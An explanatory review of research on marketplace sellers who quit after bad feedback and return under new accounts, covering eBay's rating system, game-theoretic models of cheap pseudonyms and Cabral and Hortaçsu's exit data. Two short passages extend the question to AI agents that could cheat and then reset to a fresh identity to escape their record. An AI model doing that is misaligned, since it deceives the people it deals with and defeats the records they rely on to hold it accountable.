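# Sellers who leave online marketplaces after bad feedback and return under new accounts: the evidence, and what it suggests for AI agents

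## How marketplace feedback works, and why re-entry is hard to see

On online marketplaces such as eBay, Amazon Marketplace and China's Taobao, buyers and sellers have usually never met. The buyer pays first, and the seller may then ship something worse than the listing promised, or nothing at all. Few buyers will go to court over a €30 parcel. Marketplaces deal with this through feedback. After the sale the buyer rates the seller, the site publishes the rating, and later buyers read it before deciding whether to pay. A seller who cheats keeps the money from that sale but loses some future customers.

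Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, traces the same principle back to the long-distance trade of the Middle Ages. Wibral notes that online trade differs greatly because a reputation belongs to a user name, which the seller can abandon, rather than to the merchant. Economists have worried about this for more than twenty years. They have learned a good deal about how often badly rated accounts stop selling, but much less about how often the people behind them come back.

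### The feedback record on eBay

eBay introduced feedback in February 1996, a few months after its first auction. At first any user could rate any other, whether or not the two had traded. Since February 2000 every rating has had to relate to a particular transaction, as Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, recount. Sellers could also rate buyers, which distorted the results, because a buyer who left a negative rating risked getting one back. eBay made two changes in response. In May 2007 it added detailed seller ratings: one to five stars for the item description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. It publishes these only as averages, so the seller cannot work out who gave what. In May 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving buyers anything but a positive rating.

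Today an eBay buyer can rate a purchase positive, neutral or negative and add a short comment, which is permanent according to eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings*. The public ratings and comments attached to one account make up its feedback record. According to eBay's *Feedback profiles*, a visitor to the record sees an overall score, the percentage of positive ratings, recent comments, the detailed ratings and the member's registration date. eBay has displayed that date since March 2003, so buyers can spot a new account. Members can hide the comments on their profile, but then they cannot sell.

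In the period Klein and colleagues studied, an account's score was the number of members who had left it mostly positive ratings minus the number who had left it mostly negative ones. The score grows with volume, so a large seller with many unhappy customers can still have a high one. The percentage is closer to a measure of quality. According to Web Retailer's seller guide, *eBay Feedback*, it covers only the last 12 months, leaves out neutral ratings, and ignores repeat purchases by the same buyer in the same week. A bad month therefore drops out of the percentage after a year, so a patient seller can wait instead of changing accounts.

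Nearly all users have a high percentage of positive ratings. In a sample of about 15,000 users that Klein and colleagues drew from eBay's US site in May 2007, the median was 100 percent and the mean was 99.09 percent. A user with 97.1 percent was at the fifth percentile, and a small seller needs only a handful of negative ratings to fall that low.

eBay has since begun to fill in some of the ratings itself. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* told UK sellers that from the end of April 2025 they would receive an automatic positive rating seven days after a tracked, on-time delivery, provided the buyer had left no feedback and reported no problem. The automatic rating counts towards both the score and the percentage, and a buyer's own rating replaces it. New sellers had this benefit before everyone else. A fresh account can now build up a respectable record from customers who never wrote a word, which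 probably shortens the time it looks new.

### One invented seller

Suppose Mara sells used camera lenses on eBay and has 60 positive ratings. Each time a buyer pays, she could send a lens with a scratch that the listing did not mention. *Moral hazard* is this temptation to be less careful or honest than promised because buyers cannot check beforehand. Some of Mara's competitors are habitually careless or dishonest, and buyers cannot tell which ones from the listings. Economists call the presence of such hidden bad sellers *adverse selection*. Feedback can reduce moral hazard by making Mara behave better, or adverse selection by driving out the worst of her competitors.

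One spring Mara gives in and sells eight scratched lenses. They earn her eight negative ratings, and her positive share falls to 60 out of 68, or about 88%. She stops selling. This is an *exit*, which means that an account stops selling or ceases to exist, whatever its owner does next. If Mara later sells on eBay under another account, that is *re-entry*. She might have an innocent reason, such as a lost password or a new line of business. But if she dropped the first account to get rid of the eight negatives and starts again as a newcomer, that is an *identity reset*, which computer scientists also call whitewashing. Every reset includes an exit and a re-entry, but many exits lead to no re-entry.

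When Mara starts again with no history, a lens that fetched €100 when she had 60 positive ratings and no negatives might fetch €90, or it might not sell. This is the *newcomer penalty*, meaning the lower prices, fewer sales or lower trust that an account without a record meets. She also has to spend half an hour registering, and perhaps get a second phone number. The time and money this takes are the *identity cost*. The two are worth separating because buyers' distrust creates the first, while the platform's registration rules largely determine the second.

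Honest beginners also face the newcomer penalty. Buyers cannot tell a real newcomer from someone in Mara's position, as Wibral notes, so other sellers' resets give buyers reason to distrust both.

A platform can also check who its sellers are. An account has a *verified identity* if the platform has tied it to a person or firm it has checked, which lets it link a second account to the first. For example, eBay's *Account holds, restrictions & suspensions*, written for sellers in South East Asia, tells suspended members to send a government identity document and a proof of address from the last three months, both in the name on the account. Such a link lets eBay act against Mara's second account, but buyers don't learn about it unless eBay tells them.

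### Researchers see accounts

An economist who downloads public profiles every month will at some point see Mara's account stop receiving ratings, but the profile will seldom show why. She may have retired or moved to a different marketplace, or eBay may have suspended her. She may also have changed her user name, shifted her trade to a second account she had held for years, or opened a new one to escape the eight negatives. Ordinary users have the same problem. In *Item I bought*, a thread on eBay's UK forum, a buyer finds that a seller is "no longer a registered user" and asks what that means. The only person who replies guesses that eBay removed the seller for breaking a rule.

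A change of user name is the easiest of these cases to sort out. According to How-To Geek's *How to Change Your eBay Username*, eBay lets members rename themselves once every 30 days, and the feedback score moves to the new name, so sellers can't escape bad feedback this way. But a program that looks up the old name will find no one there and may wrongly record the seller as having left. Klein and colleagues put substantial effort into following renamed users because they would otherwise have counted them as exits.

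Klein and colleagues defined exit as the date of a user's last rating during the study, which they call a proxy. This measure can count sellers as gone when they are still trading without receiving ratings, or when they have paused and resume after the study ends. The problem of pauses affected the last three months of the data, so the researchers cut off their analysis of exit at April 2009. The measure can also miss sellers who leave, because buyers receive ratings too, and a person who stops selling but keeps shopping still looks active.

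Their counts also show that quiet accounts rarely disappear. They could download 14,937 profiles in June 2007 and 14,360 of them two years later, a loss of under 4 percent. Over the same period, the number of online profiles that had received no rating for a year rose from 994 to 2,836. Counting only deleted profiles would have missed most of the accounts that had gone quiet.

Re-entry is much harder to observe. Klein and colleagues followed a fixed list of accounts, so, as they note, their data hold no information about sellers entering the market. If one of their sellers opened a new account in 2008, it was not on the list. Sampling new accounts as well would not have solved the problem, because nothing in a new public profile links it to an old one. Wibral calls identity changes "inherently difficult to observe in field data".

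A second account doesn't prove anything by itself either, because eBay allows members to hold several, for instance one for buying and one for selling, or one for each product line. Under eBay's *Using multiple accounts policy*, members may not register new accounts, or switch to existing ones, to avoid restrictions, limits or "other policy consequences". A suspended seller who returns therefore has good reason to hide any link to the old account. If Mara's scratched lenses have brought her bad ratings but no restriction, the policy as worded does not plainly forbid her to start over. eBay may extend restrictions from one account to a member's linked accounts, but the policy has no similar provision for ratings.

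A finding that accounts with many negative ratings close more often than others fits two explanations equally well. Feedback may have pushed bad sellers out of the market, or the same people may be selling again under new accounts with clean records, in which case buyers know less about them than before.

### What each kind of evidence can observe

Seller histories are the most plentiful evidence. They record an account's ratings month by month, so they can show when it became inactive and whether complaints accumulated beforehand. Cabral and Hortaçsu's study of eBay sellers is the best-known example. These histories measure exit but don't directly show where the owner went.

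In a laboratory market, researchers can observe resets directly by giving sellers the option to erase their ratings and recording each time someone uses it. Wibral ran one market with that option and an otherwise identical one without it. This addresses a second difficulty he raises, that even a researcher who could see resets on a real platform would struggle to find the same platform without them. But the setting was far from real trade, since his participants were students who played for about an hour and could erase their records for free. Such an experiment can show how the option changes behavior, but not how many eBay sellers use it. Field experiments, in which researchers sell matching goods through old and new accounts, measure the newcomer penalty, not resets.

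A third approach is record linkage, in which researchers match an old account to a new one using details that appear in both, such as a business address. A correct match shows that a seller actually returned. But this method misses sellers who change those details, who are likely to be the ones with the most to hide, so the resulting count is best treated as a minimum.

The platforms have the richest data. eBay says it keeps sellers' names, mail and IP addresses and bank details, and can use them to trace new accounts to suspended ones. It also warns suspended sellers that its "sophisticated data linking methods" will detect a new account. The warning deserves some caution, because eBay wrote it to discourage people from returning and gives no detection rate. Some of the links are presumably wrong, since eBay invites members to appeal if it has linked their accounts in error. eBay also cannot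 count the returns it fails to detect.

Outsiders sometimes get access to a platform's internal data. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) built a measure of seller quality based on the share of all a seller's transactions that drew positive feedback. The public cannot see this measure because eBay does not show buyers the total number of transactions. They tested it in a controlled experiment that favored better sellers. Linked accounts could be studied the same way, but platforms rarely publish what they know about them.

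The same problem now arises for AI agents, which can build public records under identities that may cost only cents to create. For both people and agents, the question is how well a record can deter bad behavior when its owner is free to abandon it. Much depends on how badly the market treats newcomers. If buyers distrust them enough, Mara does better to keep her account and improve her 88 percent rating than to start over. Friedman and Resnick's model shows when that is the case.

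## When theory says a fresh start pays

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, found that most cooperation can survive even when anyone can freely discard a name, provided that people with established names treat newcomers badly. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation.

### A game with disposable names

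The model is more general than a marketplace. In each round, every player in a large group meets a new random partner, and the two play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If both cheat, each earns nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Cheating therefore earns a player 1 more in that round, whatever the partner does.

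After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number of new players arrives. If α is 0.1, a player stays for ten rounds on average. Before each round, players can take new names at no cost. Everyone sees the full history of every name but not the person behind it, so a player who has just changed names looks the same as a new arrival.

If names were permanent, cooperation would be easy to sustain. Players would cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, so a cheat would gain 1 now and lose 2 in the next round. This fails when new names are free, because the cheat can avoid the punishment by returning under another name.

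In principle, a harsher rule under which everybody stops cooperating forever as soon as anybody cheats could still work, because a new name offers no escape from it. But Friedman and Resnick add occasional mistakes, so that with a small probability a player who means to cooperate cheats by accident. On eBay, a parcel lost in the post might look like cheating. In a large population somebody slips in almost every round, and since one slip ends all cooperation under the harsh rule, average earnings fall to zero.

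### Newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Two veterans in good standing cooperate, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer must cooperate and the veteran cheats some of the time. Veterans who break these rules do best to take a new name and start again as newcomers.

The veterans have to cheat newcomers just often enough to cancel the gain from cheating and starting over, which is 1. Leaving mistakes aside, a cheat is still playing in the next round with probability 1 − α. If the next partner is a veteran, the cheat loses 2 whenever the veteran collects dues. If the partner is another newcomer, the cheat loses the 1 that a veteran could have collected. Newcomers make up a share α of the population, so the average loss is 2 − α each time dues apply. If q is the probability that they apply, the arrangement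 holds when

(1 − α) × (2 − α) × q = 1.

With α at 0.1, veterans must cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time. That is harsh on newcomers, but the group loses little overall. Average earnings are lower than under full cooperation by a fraction α/(2 − α), which is about 5 percent when players stay for ten rounds and 1 percent when they stay for fifty.

In practice, the dues newcomers face are milder. Friedman and Resnick suggest that new eBay sellers pay them by accepting lower prices. They also cite a study of people who went online to trade cards for the game Magic, where the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for one in return.

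In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Friedman and Resnick prove that when α is below 0.3, mistakes are rare and the population is large, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than the dues do. Players will want to cheat and come back under a new name unless veterans expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers. Every act of cheating reduces the group's total earnings by 1, so the best arrangement creates this gap with as little cheating as possible. Having veterans cheat newcomers requires the least cheating, because each act both lowers newcomers' earnings and raises veterans'. Starting newcomers on small stakes would be less efficient, because nobody gains what the newcomers give up.

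Imposing dues only on returning cheats would be fairer, but nobody can tell them from honest newcomers. Honest newcomers face dues too, because any leniency toward them would also extend to every returning cheat. The group could waive dues after any round in which nobody cheated, but a large population has hardly any such rounds.

The theorem sets an upper limit on cooperation under idealized conditions. Players in Friedman and Resnick's model see every past action, while eBay's buyers see only the ratings other buyers chose to leave. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that real buyers will impose the right dues on newcomers.

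### Two remedies and their drawbacks

The simplest remedy is an entry fee for each new name. If the fee is high enough, nobody gains by cheating and starting again, and veterans can treat newcomers well. The organizer could share the proceeds among the players so that no money is wasted. But then some people would stay just to collect their share, and those who expected to stay only briefly would not recover the fee.

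If the organizer keeps the money, the fee burdens poorer players more. Friedman and Resnick imagine a population where the poor feel the full cost of each unit of money and the wealthy feel a hundredth of it. With α at 0.1, deterring a wealthy cheat requires a fee of about 111 units, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 is roughly 1. A lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10, so no poor player would join. A refundable bond is another option, but it requires an authority to decide who has misbehaved.

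Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary issues each person one special name per marketplace or forum, and players distrust anyone who doesn't use one. The name need not reveal its owner. They explain the cryptography with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a slip of paper and seals it inside. The intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, confirms that this is a first application and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip, so the intermediary certifies the name without seeing it.

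In the model this restores almost full cooperation without excluding the poor. But the intermediary still has to check real identities, and a determined cheat could apply in other people's names. Someone must also decide how much activity one name should cover. A single name for all online trade would give buyers a long history to judge by, but it would also link activities that people want to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys, in Friedman and Resnick's example.

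### The break-even condition

The same reasoning applies to a single seller. Call the one-time gain from cheating G and the identity cost K. Let *Good*, *Bad* and *New* stand for the future profit the seller can expect from an account with a good record, a damaged record and no record. After cheating, the seller can carry on with the damaged record or pay K and start again, and will choose whichever is worth more. Cheating pays when

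G > *Good* − the larger of *Bad* and (*New* − K).

Resetting pays when

*New* − K > *Bad*.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) gives AI agents the same two fallbacks.

*Good* minus *New* is the newcomer penalty, added up over all the sales it affects. For a seller who would reset after cheating, cheating pays if the gain exceeds the newcomer penalty plus the identity cost. Making bad ratings more damaging will not deter this seller, because they do not plan to keep the ratings. If a new account costs only cents, almost all of the deterrence has to come from the newcomer penalty.

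The condition assumes that cheating always shows up in the record. If it shows up only half the time, the expected loss is half as large, and a smaller gain is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Sellers can also leave for good, and will if neither keeping the bad record nor opening a new account is worth more than what they could earn elsewhere. A seller about to retire has few future sales to lose, so neither a bad record nor a newcomer penalty is much of a deterrent.

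Mara, the invented lens seller, hides the scratches on eight lenses and gets €40 extra for each, or €320 in all. These amounts and those that follow are also invented. She expects to sell 100 more lenses over the following year. If she keeps the damaged record, each will sell for €5 less, a loss of €500. If she opens a new account, she spends €20 worth of time and money and accepts a discount on her first 20 sales. Only that discount varies in the table.

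| Newcomer discount per sale | Cost of starting again | Cost of keeping the bad record | Cheaper choice after cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €220 | €500 | Start again | Yes, by €100 |
| €20 | €420 | €500 | Start again | No, she loses €100 |
| €30 | €620 | €500 | Keep the record | No, she loses €180 |

Cheating stops being profitable when the discount reaches €15, but opening a new account remains cheaper than keeping the old one until the discount reaches €24. Between these amounts, Mara would not cheat on purpose, but she would still open a new account if a careless courier earned her the same eight negatives. A reset therefore does not prove that the seller cheated. Raising the discount above €24 has no further effect on Mara, because she would already keep her old account, but honest newcomers would still have to offer the larger discount.

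### Where should a new record start?

The platform chooses what a new account's record looks like on the first day, and buyers decide how much to discount the account. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) works out what the platform should choose. In the model, a seller makes one sale per period and can take care over it at a cost. Care makes a negative rating less likely but cannot rule it out. The site shows roughly how many of the seller's last N ratings were negative.

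If new accounts are free and start with a clean record, a seller will drop the old account after a single negative rating. Negative ratings then deter nobody, so sellers always cheat and buyers expect them to. Dellarocas proposes starting every new account with the worst possible record, N negatives out of N ratings. No existing account can then have a worse record than a new one, so nobody gains by starting over.

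Honest newcomers lose money while they work off these unearned negatives. If the site shows the last N ratings, the loss is N times the cost of care, divided by how much care reduces the chance of a negative rating (with a small adjustment for the delay before later profits arrive). If care costs €10 per sale and cuts that chance from 99 percent to 1 percent, a newcomer loses a little over €10 when the site shows only the latest rating, and about €306 when it shows the last 30. Dellarocas proves that when new accounts are free, no system that publishes all or part of a seller's rating history can do better than showing only the latest rating.

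This result depends on the assumption that buyers already know how capable each seller is. If some sellers are incompetent or habitually dishonest, a longer record would help buyers identify them, so a real marketplace would probably be unwise to throw it away.

Dellarocas suggested that eBay might start new members with several negative ratings. eBay instead gives sellers, including new ones, automatic positive ratings for tracked deliveries. But this fits another of Dellarocas's results, that a site should count a missing rating as positive.

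### When some sellers are better than others

Buyers may also infer something from the fact that a seller's name is new. *Reputation-Driven Industry Dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) models a market in which some firms are competent and others inept, and buyers see only noisy signs of which is which. A firm's reputation is the probability buyers give to its being competent. Firms can change their names for free, and in the equilibrium the paper studies, a firm does so as soon as its reputation falls below a newcomer's.

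The newcomer's reputation in turn depends on who uses new names. If only failing firms did, buyers would value a new name at the average quality of those firms, and the better ones would keep their old names. That would lower the average, so more firms would do the same, until no firm changed its name. Competent firms that really are new prevent this by raising the average. In one numerical example, competent new firms equal to 2.5 percent of the market arrive each period, and buyers give a new name a 26 percent chance of belonging to a competent firm. If no competent new firms arrive, that chance is 5 percent, the lowest possible, and no firm changes its name.

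Competent firms also drop their names after a run of bad luck, but inept firms do so more often. Older names therefore have better reputations on average, though age never proves that a firm is competent. In the model, a competent firm that drops its name always re-enters because it expects to earn a profit. An inept firm is indifferent between re-entering and staying out, because competition has pushed its expected profit from a new name down to zero.

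Vial and Zurita's firms change identity at a sharp threshold. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2004), the decision is more gradual because the cost of changing identity varies randomly from period to period. Sellers become more likely to change identity as their negatives accumulate, and less likely as their positives do. Even before leaving, a seller who gets a first negative stops making an effort, because buyers now think less of the seller and there is less reputation to protect. Further negatives then arrive faster. This holds only if sellers are moderately patient. If they care enough about the future, almost any pattern of behavior can be an equilibrium.

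Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Incentives and Reputation when Names can be Replaced*, found that the option to reset can strengthen a seller's reasons to behave, whereas in the cases so far it has only weakened them. If a firm has a given reputation and wants to keep it, better prospects under a new name always make effort less valuable. But a firm with a terrible reputation may have stopped trying because one good result would hardly change buyers' minds. A fresh start can give it a reason to try again.

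In one of their examples, raising the newcomer's reputation from 2 to 10 percent makes effort worthwhile for competent firms at every level of reputation. Raising it to 40 percent means effort is no longer worthwhile for any firm with a reputation below 50 percent. The benefit depends on fairly narrow conditions, including a moderate cost of effort and bad reputations that are very hard to repair. Even so, it is a reason for caution about once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which would prevent firms from leaving a bad reputation behind by starting over.

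Sellers would have even more freedom if they could delete individual bad ratings and keep the good ones. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a long-lived player can erase past actions at a low cost. If none of the players is committed to honesty, they all take the least cooperative action throughout. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024), randomly matched players choose which signals about their past to disclose, and the highest level of cooperation they can sustain does not rise steadily with how long they expect to stay. In Friedman and Resnick's game, where a player can drop a whole record but not edit it, longer stays do bring more cooperation.

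### Predictions to test

Sellers with more negative ratings should exit more often, and those with a long run of positive ratings should exit less often, because a seller with 6,000 good ratings has more to lose than Mara with 60. It is easy to check which accounts stop selling, but in Cabral and Hortaçsu's model, exit means secretly changing identity, which public profiles seldom reveal.

Complaints should also cluster shortly before an exit. Sellers may put in less effort after a first negative rating, or they may have already decided to leave and cheat their last few buyers because they no longer worry about future sales. Friedman and Resnick exclude the second possibility by assuming that players don't know in advance when they will leave. Either way, this is an *opportunistic exit*, meaning one preceded by an unusual concentration of negative feedback. Ratings alone will rarely show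 whether the complaints caused the decision to leave or followed from it.

If a platform changes its rules so that bad ratings do more damage, and newcomers fare no worse than before, more badly rated sellers should abandon their accounts. Cheaper registration should have a similar effect, and should also lead sellers to return under new accounts more often.

Buyers should pay less to a new account than to one with a good record, and the discount should be larger where new accounts cost little to open and honest newcomers are scarce. Wibral used laboratory markets to test whether buyers become warier when sellers can reset. If resets are free, a new account should also do no better than the worst-rated account still trading. If Mara could sell more easily as a newcomer than with her 88 percent rating, and registering cost her next to nothing, she should already have abandoned her old account.

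## Exit after negative feedback in eBay seller histories

eBay sellers with few positive ratings were much more likely to stop selling than those with many, and the sellers who stopped had drawn an unusual number of complaints in their last few sales. Cabral and Hortaçsu found both patterns in a study that they first circulated in 2004 and published in 2010. They did not find out whether any of those sellers came back.

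### The 819 sellers

Between October 2002 and March 2003, Cabral and Hortaçsu downloaded data on eBay auctions of four products: an IBM Thinkpad laptop (average price $580), a set of silver proof coins ($78), a small gold coin ($50) and a Beanie Baby teddy bear (just under $11). Each product varies little between sellers, which makes the sellers easier to compare. According to the FBI, laptops and Beanie Babies drew the most complaints of online auction fraud.

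These auctions gave a sample of 819 sellers. The median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative, and more than a quarter had no negatives. Cabral and Hortaçsu counted neutral ratings as negatives because eBay users seemed to read them that way.

eBay showed the details of past auctions for only 30 days, but a seller's ratings went back to the beginning. Cabral and Hortaçsu therefore used the number of ratings as a proxy for sales. This works if buyers are equally likely to rate every kind of seller. In a batch of sales they could observe directly, about 41 percent had drawn a rating, and neither the seller's size nor the share of negatives predicted which ones. Only six of those ratings were negative or neutral, though, so the check can't show whether unhappy buyers tend to keep quiet.

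### What a first negative does to sales

In the published version, a seller's weekly sales growth fell from about 5 percent before the first negative rating to about −8 percent after it. At those rates, a laptop seller making 100 sales a week would make just over 70 a week four weeks later, instead of about 120. The 2006 draft reported a fall from 7 to −7 percent for laptops, and drops of 13 to 18 percentage points for the other products. Second and third negative ratings had no comparable effect.

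A seller whose service was already getting worse might lose sales and receive a negative rating at about the same time, without the rating causing the lost sales. Cabral and Hortaçsu checked this by looking at buyers who clicked "negative" by mistake and then wrote a comment such as "Great to deal with". For 41 sellers whose first negative was a mistake like this, sales growth still fell, from 14 percent to −12 percent. The group is small, but nothing suggests that these sellers' service had slipped.

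The first negative rating probably does hurt sales, though it is less clear how, since buyers may bid less often or the seller may list fewer items. The check does not rule out another explanation, which is that negatives are more likely to arrive in busy weeks and sales tend to drop after a busy week anyway, whether or not the rating was a mistake. But in that case sales should also have dropped after second and third negatives, and they did not.

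Among 311 sellers with several negative ratings, the first came after 241 sales on average and the second after only 189 more. Cabral and Hortaçsu found no sign that buyers had become readier to complain. The buyers who left first negatives were no harsher in their other ratings than those who left later ones. A student who compared pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the second one nastier 51 percent of the time. Cabral and Hortaçsu concluded that the sellers had changed, as their model predicts.

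### Who had gone by January 2004

In the first week of January 2004, Cabral and Hortaçsu looked up all 819 sellers again. Of these, 152 had made no transactions in the previous 45 days, although this was the busiest season of the year, and another 104 had account names that were no longer valid. Counting both groups as exits gives 256 sellers, or 31 percent.

They then estimated how the probability of exit varied with the ratings a seller had in May 2003. It fell from about 60 percent for a seller with 10 positives to about 20 percent for one with 10,000. The estimate gives the number of positives as logarithms from 1 to 4, which appear to be base 10 because the 2004 draft by Cabral and Hortaçsu describes a one-unit rise as a tenfold increase. On the same estimate, a seller with 60 positives, like the invented Mara, had a roughly even chance of being gone by January.

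This fits the prediction that sellers with more to lose will stay. But it is a poor test of the effect of bad feedback, because the number of positive ratings mostly reflects how much a person has sold. A seller with ten ratings may have been clearing out an attic, and might easily go 45 days without selling anything.

The evidence on negatives is weaker. Sellers with more of them were more likely to exit, but the estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could well be due to chance. (One sentence in the 2006 draft has the relationship backwards and describes sellers with *fewer* negatives as more likely to exit. The coefficient in the table is positive.)

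Cabral and Hortaçsu tried four definitions of exit in their 2004 draft. Two of these also counted 61 people who had stopped selling on eBay but still bought there. The last two columns give the estimated change in the probability of exit, in percentage points.

| What counts as exit | Sellers | Share of 819 | Ten times as many negatives | Ten times as many positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transactions for 45 days | 152 | 19% | +9.0 | −14.3 |
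| The same, or still buying but not selling | 213 | 26% | +7.1 | −18.1 |
| No transactions for 45 days, or invalid name | 256 | 31% | +8.5 | −13.6 |
| Any of these | 317 | 39% | +6.6 | −17.0 |

The estimates for positives are highly significant in every row, but for negatives only the estimate in the first row is significant at the 5 percent level. Cabral and Hortaçsu report in their abstract that sellers with lower reputations are more likely to exit. That is true if reputation means the length of the record, but the support is borderline if it means complaints.

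### The last 25 sales

Sellers who left eBay received negative feedback at a higher rate just before they left. Cabral and Hortaçsu collected the last 25 sales of each exiting seller whose record they could still find, excluding those who had kept buying. On average, 4.38 percent of these sales drew a negative, compared with 1.61 percent over the same sellers' whole histories. The difference is statistically significant but small in absolute terms, at about 1.1 negatives in 25 sales instead of the usual 0.4.

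A few cases were much more extreme. One seller had 22,755 positives and had received only 54 negatives before her last 25 sales. Those 25 sales brought 11 more negatives.

Cabral and Hortaçsu classed an exit as opportunistic if the share of negatives in the last 25 sales was more than twice the seller's lifetime share. They found that sellers with more negatives in May 2003 were significantly more likely to leave this way. Going from 10 negatives to 100 raised the probability by about ten percentage points. The pattern was strong among gold coin sellers, weaker among laptop sellers, and absent among sellers of silver coins or Beanie Babies.

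Part of this result may come from how "opportunistic" exits are defined. One negative in 25 sales is 4 percent, so a single complaint is enough to make an exit "opportunistic" for any seller whose lifetime share is below 2 percent. If negatives arrive at random, a seller who gets them on 1 percent of sales has a 22 percent chance of at least one in the last 25, compared with 5 percent for a seller who gets them on 0.2 percent of sales. The first seller is therefore more likely to fit the definition, even if neither has changed their behavior. The comparison of 4.38 with 1.61 percent does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that complaints increase before an exit.

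### Did the decision or the complaints come first?

The seller with 22,755 positive ratings may have decided to quit and then taken money for goods she never meant to send. A long record of good ratings makes this more profitable, because buyers trust it until the first complaints appear. Or she may have run into trouble. Cabral and Hortaçsu give the example of a seller who has to move farther from a shipping depot, so parcels go out late, complaints increase, and eventually the business is no longer worth continuing.

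Under both explanations, the seller's record shows a run of complaints and then no further activity. The explanations differ in when the seller decided to leave, which can't be determined from ratings. Cabral and Hortaçsu suspect from anecdotes that many of these sellers cheated on purpose, but they say that telling the two explanations apart would take more research.

Feedback works if complaints drive careless sellers out, but harsher ratings will not deter sellers if they plan their exit before the complaints arrive.

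More detailed data might help show which sellers planned to cheat. Such a seller would probably list more goods than usual in the final weeks, perhaps at tempting prices, and most complaints would be about goods that never arrived. Cabral and Hortaçsu sorted first and second negatives by the buyer's reason. Items that never arrived accounted for 10 percent of the first negatives and 13 percent of the second. An obvious next step would be to sort the complaints from the last 25 sales the same way.

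eBay itself may also have ended some of these careers. When it suspended a seller in 2008, DeBord (2008), in *eBay’s “kellysheroesmilitaria” No Longer A Registered User*, noted that the account was still visible with the status "No longer a registered user", and that its recent feedback activity could still be dated. If eBay treated suspended accounts the same way in 2004, some of the 152 inactive sellers may have been suspended. Their late complaints would then have led to an exit that they did not choose.

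### Invalid names and missing returns

Some of the 104 sellers with invalid names may only have renamed their accounts. The rule described by How-To Geek, which lets sellers keep their feedback when they change names, dates back to at least 2009. In *Changing User ID*, a thread from that year on eBay's Canadian forum, a member quoted eBay's instructions, which said that the score would move to the new name. eBay also showed a "Changed ID" icon next to the new name for 30 days, so buyers had some warning.

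The thread dates from five years after Cabral and Hortaçsu's check, so the same rule may not have applied in 2003. If it did, and if all 104 sellers had changed their names, the exit rate would fall from 31 to 19 percent, but the relationship between ratings and exit would hardly change, as the first and third rows of the table show.

The data don't show how many sellers re-entered. In the abstract of the 2004 version, Cabral and Hortaçsu raised the possibility, suggested by their model, that badly rated sellers leave and then "re-enter under a new identity". They measured only exit, as either 45 days without a transaction or a name that no longer worked, so anywhere from none to all of the 256 sellers could have returned under other names.

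There is some indirect evidence that many sellers kept their accounts after a first negative. Cabral and Hortaçsu point out that one might expect sellers to drop an account at once if new accounts are easy to open and a first negative does so much damage. The sellers who joined after sampling began in October 2002 had short histories and little to lose by starting over, but of the 28 who received a negative, 20 stayed long enough to receive another. The remaining eight had made 171 further transactions on average since their only negative.

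The newcomer penalty may explain why. Cabral and Hortaçsu suggest that a new seller may face lower prices or slow early sales, or may have to spend time as a buyer first. The share of sellers who had started out mainly by buying ranged from 22 percent for laptops to 38 percent for Beanie Babies. Positive ratings seem easier and cheaper to earn as a buyer, and anecdotal evidence suggests that other members did not distinguish them from ratings earned by selling. Someone returning under a new name could therefore have avoided part of the penalty by making a series of small purchases.

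### Sellers who left too early to be counted

The sample includes only sellers who were offering one of the four products between October 2002 and March 2003. It therefore misses anyone who opened an account in 2001, cheated a few buyers and left before October 2002. This survivor bias means the sample contains too many sellers who lasted.

The bias mainly affects the results that look backward. Sellers who quit soon after an early first negative are missing, so the histories probably make a first negative look less damaging than it was, and make it seem to arrive later in a career. Cabral and Hortaçsu repeated the comparison of waiting times using only the 28 recent sellers with a negative. The second negative still came sooner than the first, after 174 sales instead of 257. (For sellers with only one negative, they assumed that the second would take as long as the first.)

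The exit results follow sellers forward from May 2003 to January 2004, so early departures cannot distort them in the same way. But these sellers were fairly established, and half had about 400 or more positives. This kind of sample is most likely to miss people who open an account, cheat and move on within weeks. The analysis of the last 25 sales also leaves out the 104 invalid names, because their records were unavailable. If any of those accounts ended in a burst of fraud, the 4.38 percent figure is too low.

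### Larger samples from darknet markets

Two later studies of darknet markets followed many more sellers. These websites mainly sell illegal drugs, and people reach them through anonymity software. Buyers rate sellers much as they do on eBay, but they cannot take a dishonest seller to court.

In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024) studied about 16,000 vendor accounts on eight anonymous online markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. They treated a vendor as gone after the last week with a rated sale, unless that sale fell in the market's final two weeks. They estimated how a vendor's average rating related to the hazard, the chance that an active vendor disappears in the next short period. To separate the effects of reputation and size, they compared vendors in the same earnings quartile.

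| Market | Vendors | Change in hazard for one more point of average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2,336 | −50% |
| Pandora | 459 | −31% (not significant) |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 1,202 | −49% |
| Agora | 1,961 | −39% |
| Evolution | 2,352 | −42% |
| Alphabay | 6,101 | −33% |
| Hansa | 1,309 | −50% |
| Nemesis | 372 | −64% |

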